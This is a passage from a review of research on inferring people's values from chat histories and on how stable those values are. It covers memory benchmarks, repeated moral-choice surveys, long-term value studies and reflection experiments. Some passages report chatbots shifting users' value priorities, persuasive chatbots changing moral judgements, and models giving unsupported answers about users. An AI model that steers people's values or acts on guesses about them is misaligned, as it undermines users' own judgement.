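Sometimes a model should draw no conclusion from a user's history. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 20 invented users with histories of text, photos and voice messages. For 819 of the 2,674 questions, the history has too little evidence for an answer, and the model should choose the option that says so. In one version of the test, where the histories include explicit statements of other facts about the user, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini correctly chose that option 52% of the time with no history and 17% of the time with the full history, so having more material made it more likely to give an unsupported answer.

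Averaged over the memory systems in that version, GPT-5.4-mini declined correctly 38% of the time, and Qwen3.6, an open model, 63%. Both declined correctly much more often when facts about the user appeared only in the background of photos and recordings, but Hu and colleagues think this was because the models missed those clues and had nothing to misuse. More detailed descriptions of the photos helped the models answer other questions but reduced correct refusals by 17 points.

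A high refusal rate does not guarantee good judgment either. One memory system running on GPT-5.4-mini declined correctly 98% of the time, but it scored 35% on questions that the history could answer, barely above the 29% that the model got without any history.

### Invented histories and real ones

These studies differ in where the histories came from and in what they count as a correct answer.

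| Study | Histories | Standard for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Real chats between 20 people and a study chatbot | Each person's own PVQ-RR ratings |
| Dash and colleagues | Real ChatGPT histories from 80 people | What the user had written |
| Chao and colleagues | Generated | The change written into the scenario |
| Lin and colleagues | Real conversations and other dialogue collections | Annotators' judgement |
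| Hu and colleagues | Generated | The invented user's profile |

When researchers invent a user, they write the profile first and derive the messages from it, so they know which preferences a model should infer. But this also makes the user's preferences unusually easy to infer. In CUE-Mem, every openly stated preference comes up in at least two events and every implied one in at least three. Real people can care about something for years without mentioning it, or talk about little else for a month and then lose interest.

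Real histories include all of this, but they come with no record of the user's actual values to check inferences against. The PVQ-RR is a reasonable substitute, though it measures value priorities in a single sitting and may be wrong when it disagrees with the chats. None of these five studies inferred values from people's ordinary use of an assistant and then asked those people about their values several times over the following year. Such a study would be closer to what alignment researchers need.

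### What people tell an assistant

The best argument for reading values from chat histories is that they cover many occasions. An interview takes place on one day, when the person may be tired or in an unusual mood. A year of messages includes good and bad days, so software could in principle check whether a concern returns. People also reveal things in passing that they might play down if asked. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study had been telling himself a story about why he was doing a PhD, but thought his chats had revealed his wish to be rich anyway. Another said that he "shave[s] off the edges" of his views to fit a questionnaire.

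These advantages depend on people telling the assistant about the parts of life that matter to them. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, Day would know her only through her job. Another compared herself to the moon, because we see only one side of it. People are likely to consult an assistant about difficult, unfamiliar or tedious things, so a value they live by without much trouble may leave few traces. A woman who visits her grandmother every Sunday has no reason to ask for help with it, so her history might contain fifty messages about a tax dispute and none about the visits.

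More data of the same kind does not correct this selection bias. A second year of messages about work would make the software more confident in the same partial picture. Day was at least instructed to bring up new topics, which an ordinary assistant has little reason to do when someone only wants a spreadsheet fixed.

Privacy concerns make the problem worse. In Yun and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building profiles of people's values. Users who share that worry may avoid the subjects that would reveal the most. The profiles also cover people who never agreed to take part, such as one participant's mother, whose politics came up in the chats. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that rewords requests before they reach the assistant. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. The rewording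 protects the user's privacy by removing the words that show how much quitting matters to them.

The method also has no step where the person endorses the result. Participants in the moral graph trial could at least ask for changes to their card before accepting it. ChatGPT users can review and delete their memories, but someone who leaves a memory in place may not agree with it or even know it is there.

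Letting people see their profile would not be enough, as the man who gave up his rating for national security shows. Yun and colleagues suggest having users say what they think first, then showing them reasons for and against the inference along with the messages it was based on. An assistant could ask the father how much late-night gaming matters to him before telling him what it had inferred. He could then tell it about February. This would turn the method into an interview that starts from months of evidence instead of a single remark.

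Asking becomes more important as assistants do more without supervision. Personal agents now act on stored profiles when they send messages and make purchases for their users. If a chatbot suggests a late night of gaming, the father can ignore it, but an agent working from the same note might turn down a friend's invitation to breakfast, and he may not find out in time to correct it.

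## Repeated surveys of how stable people's answers are

In nearly all the studies described so far, people answered only once, so the results don't show whether they would give the same answers on another day. A few researchers have asked people more than once for the kind of concrete judgement that developers use to train AI models.

### The same patients on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of imaginary patients, described by facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make these hard to recognise, the software changed the order of the facts and which patient appeared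 on the left.

The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 59% over twenty presentations, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

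In the second and larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Response stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on three easy repeated pairs. In one of these, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 5 years and had none. Stability was between 85.8% and 87.9% on three contested pairs. In one of these, one patient had a dependent and a longer wait, while the other would gain twice as many years, and participants' choices split 53 to 47. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

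An average of 86% sounds fairly reliable, but most surveys ask each question only once. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two single surveys will agree if she gives her usual answer in both or her unusual answer in both:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

So the surveys would contradict each other about a quarter of the time. Average agreement across a group is slightly higher, because some people always give the same answer while others answer almost at random. With as much variation between people as in this study, it rises to about 80%.

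People may be no more consistent when rating a chatbot's replies than when choosing between kidney patients. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that gap could easily be chance. The 68% slightly understates their consistency, since a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs of replies that differed substantially, which should have made it easier to be consistent.

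### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that carelessness explains changed answers. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For the pair that split 53 to 47, they averaged 13.7 seconds on unusual answers and 9.1 on usual ones. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain much either, because one of the easy pairs differed on as many facts as the contested ones.

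A better explanation is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, then used those weights to calculate each patient's priority score. On the contested pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54).

This pattern can occur even if no one's values change. In the Boltzmann formula from the first section, with β at 1, a gap of 4.6 units between two options gives the better one a 99% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1.8 gives it 86%. A person with fixed weights and the same amount of randomness in every decision could therefore be almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs and sometimes change their answers on the contested ones. Boerstler and colleagues similarly point out that someone who thinks two patients have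 equal claims may choose either on a given day and still be following a consistent policy.

Close calls also make it harder to learn a person's values from their choices. People answer easy pairs reliably, but nearly everyone gives the same answers. To find out how many extra years of life would outweigh a dependent in someone's judgement, a researcher has to ask about cases near the point where that person would switch, where a single answer is least reliable.

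### Comparing the rules behind the answers

The six repeated pairs were a small part of what each person answered, so Boerstler and colleagues used the rest by fitting a statistical model to each participant's choices from each session. They then checked how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice. In the second study, two models of the same person did so for 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people's choices were only slightly more similar to their own choices in other sessions than to other people's choices.

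That comparison makes people look more changeable than they probably are. The researchers built each between-person model from all of a participant's sessions but each within-person model from only one, and models built from less data are more erratic. They also simulated respondents who always followed one strict rule, and models of those respondents agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. About half of the disagreement within a person may therefore come from the model fitting. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated respondents never made a random choice, so models of a real person who followed a fixed rule with some noise would also agree less often.

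In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, about 45 hours apart. These were presumably among the more conscientious, so the results may understate how much people's answers vary in general. Each session again had 60 pairs, now with eight facts per patient, and showed six repeated pairs twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

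The paper also gives a stricter measure of agreement between sessions, called model stability. The researchers fitted a model to each session's answers, had two such models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for the agreement one would expect by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. This scale works like the one for the kappa scores of Gemini's questionnaire answers. Model stability fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Most of the disagreement was already present between sessions a couple of days apart.

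### Noise or a change of mind

Response stability ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one participant picks patient A the first five times and patient B the last five, while another alternates between them. Both score 50%, but only the first seems to have changed his mind. To separate such cases, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures and looked at how each group's fitted models developed.

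| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied increasingly on the most important fact |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, from a more complicated start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

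The choices of people who simplified their rules don't show why they did so. They may have worked out what mattered most to them as they saw more patients, in which case an AI system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have been tired after hundreds of decisions and started looking at only one number, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide.

The group that was unstable on both measures is also hard to interpret. A model fitted to 60 partly random choices will give different weights each time, even if the person's real priorities don't change. Response times give mixed evidence about the cause. Across all participants, slower deciders were somewhat less stable, which suggests difficulty more than haste. But this group decided faster than the other group with unstable answers, which fits inattention.

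Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. When a model was trained only on a participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a language model trained on all participants' answers, the difference was 5 points. Some gap is unavoidable, because if someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 14% of the time.

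For three of the four sessions used for training, predictions for the group unstable on both measures got worse as more questions passed after training. Random variation around a fixed rule would have kept the error rate level, so something was probably drifting, perhaps people's priorities or their attention.

Both kidney studies contain data that could help separate noise from changes in people's views. Repeated pairs appeared twice within one session of about 20 minutes, when few people would have had time to rethink their morals. Differences between a person's answers to the same pair within a session are therefore a rough measure of noise, and any additional differences between sessions would suggest change. Neither paper reports this comparison in its main text, and the comparison would not explain why a lasting change occurred.

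Economists face the same difficulty. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out several tests of whether people's preferences are stable, but each relies on an assumption about the noise, for example that it is symmetric and unrelated to what people prefer. A failed test could therefore mean that the preferences are unstable or that the assumption is wrong.

A person may also have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, revive an idea from Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly random answers. People with such "non-attitudes" answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A rater who prefers reply A on 75% of occasions could have a weak preference or no opinion. If different considerations come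 to mind each time and most of them favour A, the rater has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues think training on it can be defensible. If the rater has no opinion and leans towards whichever reply is longer, training on those choices teaches the model nothing about the rater's values.

Consistent answers can also lack validity. One of their examples is a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", whatever the developer intended.

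Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices, but their data suggest that the reasons people give need checking. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings that differed most from what their choices implied, probably because they listed more considerations than they used. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and the groups did not differ reliably in how well people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

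### Schwartz's values over the years

Psychologists have followed the values in Schwartz's circle for much longer than two weeks. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a 2019 review of 25 adult samples, found that values were moderately to highly stable, even through potentially life-changing transitions, and changed little on average.

In this literature, "stability" can mean that a person keeps the same rank among other people on a given value, or that the person's own values stay in the same order. Suppose the father with the video game rates benevolence at 5 and security at 4.5. After a flood, everyone in his town, including him, rates security one point higher. His rank among his neighbours on security is unchanged, but he now ranks security, at 5.5, above benevolence. If instead his neighbours come to care more about benevolence and he doesn't change, his rank on benevolence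 falls while his own order stays the same. An assistant that has to weigh one of his concerns against another needs to know his own order.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, report both kinds of stability for 1,599 Dutch people surveyed seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between the first and last surveys averaged 0.44 across nine values for people's rank relative to one another, and 0.61 for each person's own ordering of the values. Half of the participants scored above 0.70 on the second measure, but a quarter scored below 0.47, and a few people's orderings had almost reversed. Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, changed most, with an average of 0.48.

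The rank correlation fell to 0.53 after one year, then only to 0.44 over the next eleven. People's deepest concerns are unlikely to change that fast and then settle down, which suggests that much of the first drop was noise in the questionnaire. If nobody's values had changed in the first year, the stability of the underlying values over the next eleven would be about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53). This estimate is rough, but it shows how surveys at several intervals can help separate noise from change.

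Other samples gave different results. In Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues' *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, rank correlations for 270 young adults averaged 0.69 over four years and 0.77 over the next four. By contrast, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that values keep developing after youth. In their study of German peace activists surveyed over 18 years, a little over 40% of the variation in scores was between surveys of the same person, which they attribute to change within people. But individual trends in one direction explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation, and the rest could include temporary ups and downs as well as measurement error.

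People's most important values seem to be the most stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, using a questionnaire that made them pick the most and least important value from sets of five. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 overall and 0.77 at the 80th percentile of importance. For valuing wealth, it was 0.92 at the 80th percentile and 0.25 at the 20th. If this holds generally, researchers looking for stable values could trust the top of a person's list more than the middle. Caring for family and friends was an exception, with a correlation of 0.50 at both levels. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push everyone to act on this value, whether or not it is important to them.

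People's rankings of their own values are stable partly because most people rank values in a similar order. This shared order also inflated the match between Gemini's profiles and people's own answers. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a three-year study of 465 teenagers, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) separated the shared order from the part of each profile that was distinctive to the teenager. The correlation between a teenager's earlier and later value profiles averaged 0.66 overall, but 0.45 for the distinctive part, which an assistant depends on to serve a particular person.

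Abstract values may vary slightly with the time of year. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026) found twice-yearly cycles in the average importance that 31,981 American visitors to a website gave to conformity, power, achievement and benevolence. Different people answered each week, though, so the cycles could partly reflect seasonal changes in who visits the site.

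### From steady priorities to unsteady decisions

The studies of values and of kidney choices measure stability on different scales, so a correlation of 0.61 over twelve years doesn't mean that values are less stable than choices with 86% response stability. For questions that divide people about evenly, 76% to 80% agreement between two surveys corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. By that standard, contested choices are about as stable over a few days as the Dutch participants' value scores were over a year.

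The difference has ordinary causes. A value score usually averages answers to several questions, which cancels out some of the random errors, while a choice between two patients is a single answer. A small shift in a person's concerns can also reverse a close choice while barely changing a score. If a woman's concern for people with dependents dips slightly one morning, her benevolence score hardly changes, but in a close case she gives the kidney to the other patient.

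Abstract questions also leave out the hardest part of the decision. For decades, a person can care about fairness first and saving the most years of life second without ever settling how many years would justify passing over someone who has waited longer. In Chang's terms, they lack the more comprehensive value. A questionnaire can record both concerns accurately every year without addressing that tradeoff.

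An AI system has to act in specific cases. If an assistant knows that the father puts his family before his own enjoyment, it can work out that it shouldn't book him a gaming weekend over his daughter's birthday. But it still won't know what to say on the night when he is playing with his brother from abroad. He might ask for tips on staying awake one such night and for a reminder to stop the next, even though what he cares about hasn't changed. If the assistant treats either request as his settled view, it will be wrong about half the time.

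It would do better to act on his known priorities when the options are far apart and leave the decision to him when they are close. It can't tell from one answer which case it faces, although asking how strongly he prefers an option may give a hint. When a mistake would harm someone else, as with the kidney patients, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same hard questions at different times before relying on their answers.

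## Experiments on whether reflection settles values or shifts them

People in the repeated surveys answered without help thinking the questions through. Guided interviews and reflective dialogue offer that help, which could make a person's answers more stable or just change them. Economists and psychologists have found both effects, mostly in experiments without AI. The results depend a good deal on what kind of thinking people did and how long researchers waited before asking again.

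### Ten minutes with a neutral chatbot

In a preregistered experiment from September 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested whether talking with a chatbot changes people's value priorities even when the chatbot isn't meant to change them. 200 American adults completed three rounds in one sitting of about half an hour. In each round, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a different third of the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's values questionnaire.

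The researchers picked requests in which someone's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In another, a 23-year-old who provides most of a younger sibling's care has signed a lease two hours away. In the third, taking a better-paid job in another city would mean leaving a place the person's partner likes.

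The groups differed only in the second round, and nobody used AI in the first or third. In the second round, fifty people each talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The instructions told the model to be "a thinking partner" and not to recommend anything, and they named no values. Every conversation began with the same question about the main things worth weighing. The fifty people in the control group instead read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the request.

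The main measure was personal focus. Schwartz groups openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE) together as concerned with a person's own interests, and conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST) as concerned with relations to others. Personal focus is the difference between the two averages, weighted by the number of portraits for each group of values:

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE)/7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST)/10

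A score of zero means the two sides matter equally. Centring cannot produce a shift on this measure, because it subtracts the same amount from both halves.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past 14 to 20 of every 100 people. More than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People didn't report caring much less about others, since their uncentred ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points. One task later, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

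Rahman and colleagues think the conversation briefly brought certain values to mind without changing the person's broader hierarchy of values. Even a brief shift matters if it happens while someone is making a decision. It also matters for values interviews, because an interviewer who records someone's priorities at the end of a conversation does so when this kind of influence is strongest. The researchers recommend measuring values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay.

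The shift may not have vanished completely. Between the second and third rounds, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups and rose by 0.11 in the control group, so about a third of the narrowing of the gap between them came from the control group. The study was also too small to reliably detect differences between two chatbots of less than about 0.37 points. Comparisons with the control group were presumably no more precise, so the study could easily have missed a lasting shift half the size of the original. Only in the third round did people who had talked with a chatbot vary less in how sharply they separated their more important values from their less important ones.

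It is also unclear what about the conversations caused the shift. The researchers suspect the models' leanings, because earlier audits found that leading models tend to express values typical of Western, individualistic societies. But they report no count of which values the models raised. A live model could also add new considerations, which the control text did not contain. People with a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and they might have shifted as much if they had spent that time thinking alone or talking to a friend.

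Participants used more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same request. The researchers did not score which side people advised, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice. People's ratings of the chatbot didn't predict whose answers shifted, which is another reason to be careful with the high satisfaction scores from the moral graph trial.

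Participants were advising strangers and had no stake in the outcome. By Fischhoff's reasoning, people should be harder to influence on familiar questions from their own lives. But they may talk longer and reveal more when the problem is their own, which Rahman and colleagues suggest could make the influence larger or more persistent.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Some economists think people's first choices are poor evidence of what they want because those choices contain mistakes, which people can correct when they reconsider. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each outcome was a yearly amount of money to live on from age 65.

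The same plans appeared in several forms. One showed chance events in sequence, with a 50% chance at one age and another 50% later. Another combined them into a single draw with chances of 25%. The outcomes and overall odds were identical, but in one pair of questions, 25% of students chose the first plan when they saw the sequence and 43% when they saw the single draw.

The researchers then showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either choice, both or neither. The 237 students who later returned for a second session made their choices match in 46% of the cases where they had been inconsistent. When students had circular preferences, the researchers offered them the chance to rank the options, and they did so 73% of the time.

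The second session repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks after the first. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

Students' revisions made their choices slightly riskier on average. To find out whether their attitude to risk had changed, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has some attitude to risk and makes random errors around it. The variance of the errors fell by about 70%, while the average attitude did not detectably change. That fits the idea that students were correcting mistakes, but the model assumes that inconsistencies are errors.

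Pressure to be consistent could also explain the revisions, because pointing out a contradiction suggests that it needs fixing. The researchers also showed students pairs of choices that already matched, and students changed only 1.9% of these, so they were evidently not changing answers just because someone had asked about them. But this check doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a student who wants to look consistent has no reason to change a pair that already matches.

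Students kept breaking the rule that people should make the same choice at a given point whether or not they gave up a safe option to get there. They broke it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. This is better evidence that they weren't only trying to look consistent, because if they had been, they should have fixed these cases too. Someone who has just turned down a sure income may have good reason to see the next gamble differently.

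In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) designed a stronger test, using gambles with real prizes of up to $30. They first asked people whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. For example, someone who accepted the rule against circular preferences and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. People accepted such rules about 85% of the time. They accepted reversed versions, such as one that would give this person C over A, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed.

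People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had refused it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out a conflict, people could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept both the rule and the choices that broke it in just over a third.

Someone who only wanted to appear consistent could have dropped the rule, so pressure towards consistency can't by itself explain why people changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. Many of them seem to have trusted the rule more than their own choices. They may also have felt pressure to keep the rule, because a rule stated in general terms sounds rational and giving it up may feel like admitting to being irrational. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes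 such designs as involving "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". In a shorter online study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people who did worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have made more mistakes in their original choices, or they may have given in to pressure more easily.

People seem to become somewhat more consistent when they reconsider their choices, even if nobody points out a contradiction. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, whose participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. A measure of consistency with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.68 to 0.76, so plenty of inconsistency remained.

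A student could remove every contradiction and still have unstable preferences, for example by settling on the safe plan in one session and the risky plan in the next. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by comparing students' choices across the two sessions. Before reconsidering, students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1% of the time, and afterwards 72.2% of the time. When they faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. These gains support the idea that reflection brings people closer to preferences they already have, but the gains are small compared with the drop in inconsistencies. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, since there was no control group that skipped the reconsideration.

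The students' explanations suggest that reflection settled some preferences and may have shifted others. For 46% of revisions, students said they had made a mistake the first time. For another 38%, they chose the statement "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues interpret this answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better, but the students could equally have meant it literally, that the questions had given them new preferences.

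These studies also concern a kind of conflict that is less common among values. Two descriptions of the same gamble are mathematically equivalent, so people who respond to them differently are clearly being inconsistent. But no comparable rule shows that it is a mistake to care more about achievement than about tradition.

### Asking people why

Interviewers often ask people why their values matter to them. Unlike spotting a contradiction, answering this question requires people to come up with reasons they may never have needed. In *Values as truisms* (1998), Maio and Olson proposed that many values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture shares and hardly anyone questions. Most people agree that helping others is good, for example, so they rarely have to defend the idea and may have few arguments for it.

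Maio and Olson ran three experiments with 77, 138 and 144 students. Some students listed reasons why self-transcendence values, such as equality, were important or unimportant to them, while others listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Students who analysed their values changed how important they rated those values. In the second experiment, this happened only if the researchers had not already supplied arguments for the values, which suggests that the ratings were easy to change because students lacked reasons to support them.

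A review by Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describes the change as an increase in importance, but the original paper's abstract doesn't give a direction. A change in either direction is a problem for anyone designing an interview, because asking "Why does that matter to you?" can alter the answer the interviewer wanted to record. The risk should be greatest for widely shared values such as kindness, which people are also especially likely to mention.

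People seem to hold a value more firmly once they have reasons for it. Russo and colleagues describe two later experiments by Mark Bernard, Maio and James Olson, with 75 and 70 students. In the first, some students wrote reasons for or against equality, then read an essay attacking it. Afterwards, they rated equality as more important than students who had not prepared, by 0.57 standard deviations. In the second, reading a ready-made list of twenty reasons also helped protect the value. Reflection may therefore unsettle a value at first and make it more stable later, but other people's arguments can do the same. If a value survives a challenge, that doesn't show that the person's reasons for it came from their own experience.

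Thinking about the reasons for a value may also lead people to act on it more than a reminder of the value alone would. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior: The motivating effect of reasons*, comparing the effect of bringing a value to mind with that of bringing to mind both the value and the reasons for it.

Other research asks whether giving reasons makes people's judgements worse. The best-known examples are two studies by Timothy Wilson and his colleagues in the early 1990s. In one, students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them agreed less with experts' rankings than those who did not. In the other, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home tended to pick a different kind of poster than students who did not, and were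 less satisfied with it some weeks later.

Wilson proposed that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. For example, it may be easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a painting is beautiful. The jam result is weaker evidence of harm than the poster result, because a person can disagree with experts and still know what tastes good to them. In the poster study, people later judged their own choices. Both studies used small groups of students, so they are better evidence that harm can occur than of how common it is.

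Giving reasons does sometimes help. Benjamin and colleagues review research on decisions where wording affects people's choices, such as when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. Asking people to write down their reasons eliminated this effect in one experiment, but only reduced it in three experiments by other researchers. Giving reasons can also worsen performance when a task depends on feelings or sudden insight.

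The difference may be whether the considerations that matter are easy to state. Odds and numbers of lives are easy to state, but dread is harder to defend on paper. Tiberius's law student could fill a page with reasons for becoming a lawyer and leave out the dread he feels every morning. An interviewer who asks him only for reasons would probably strengthen his commitment to law. Reflecti-Mate's questions about feelings and past experience might help correct this.

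### What makes a shift last

Psychologists have also tried to change people's values. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Researchers generally reported significant changes, and the effect sizes they gave were small to medium. Most participants were students, and in 14 of the experiments researchers tried only to make self-transcendence values more important to people.

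Some of the methods asked little of participants. In one experiment, Chinese students saw ten pictures associated with either Western or Chinese culture. Western pictures raised the importance of personal values by 0.40 standard deviations, and Chinese pictures raised the importance of social values by 0.43. These changes are about as large as those after Rahman and colleagues' chatbot conversations. In another experiment, students saw an invented ranking of values that supposedly came from their peers, read about the top value, and wrote about why their peers might admire it. They came to rate that value as more important and the opposing values as less important.

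Russo and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles, which probably make values look easier to change than they are, since researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 35 studies covering both interventions and major life events, found a small average effect that varied widely between studies. Directed interventions produced medium-sized changes in self-enhancement and self-transcendence, while education and the passage of time were associated with small ones.

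According to Russo and colleagues, only two studies followed people long enough to show whether a change lasted. In one, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv developed a 30-minute exercise to make students care more about others. Students read evidence about the benefits of focusing on other people, ticked off kind things they had done, and described an occasion when they had helped someone. They then wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that kindness is important. A control group did similar tasks about personality.

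In a first experiment with 36 students, the exercise raised self-transcendence values by 0.53 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 58 students, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations after four weeks. With 29 students in each group, that estimate has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so the lasting effect may be much larger or smaller. Students in another of the experiments also became more likely to act helpfully, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which answers to give.

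In the other study, the Japanese researcher Hirose asked people to imagine living by each of a list of values and to rate how much pleasure it would give them. Immediately afterwards, they rated the values as more important. Three months later, the increase remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political debate in Japan at the time may have helped to sustain the last two, in which case the exercise explains less of the lasting change.

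| Experiment | What people did | Change at the time | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Talked with a neutral chatbot for up to ten minutes | Personal focus rose by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | No detectable difference after the next task |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Reconsidered conflicting choices | Typical number of inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2 | Part of the gain was lost after two to four weeks |
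| Arieli, Grant and Sagiv | Read about, recalled and argued for kindness for 30 minutes | Self-transcendence rose by 0.53 standard deviations | 0.43 after four weeks, in a separate experiment |
| Hirose | Imagined the pleasure of living by each value | Importance ratings rose | Three values still higher after three months |

Arieli's exercise may have had a longer-lasting effect than the chatbot conversations because it took more time, pushed students in one direction, and had them find examples in their own lives and make the argument themselves. The researchers didn't test these features separately, so we can't tell which ones mattered.

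Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin have proposed a theory that fits the pattern. A picture, song or remark can bring a value to mind automatically, but the effect fades unless something keeps renewing it. A longer-lasting change usually requires people to consciously reconsider what matters to them and connect the new view with their other beliefs. The theory is plausible but has had few long-term tests. The largest changes Russo and colleagues found were among four volunteers who spent 180 days in a sealed habitat. They see this as a reason to think long exposure matters, but four people without a comparison group are very weak evidence.

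Repetition might sustain a shift in values, which matters for AI assistants because people may talk with them every day. If one conversation makes achievement more prominent for a few minutes, a hundred similar conversations might have a lasting effect, or people might get used to the assistant and stop being affected. Rahman and colleagues list this as an open question, so their result gives little reassurance about regular use. In other research they describe, chatbots instructed to persuade shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks.

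### Contradictions, salience and reasons

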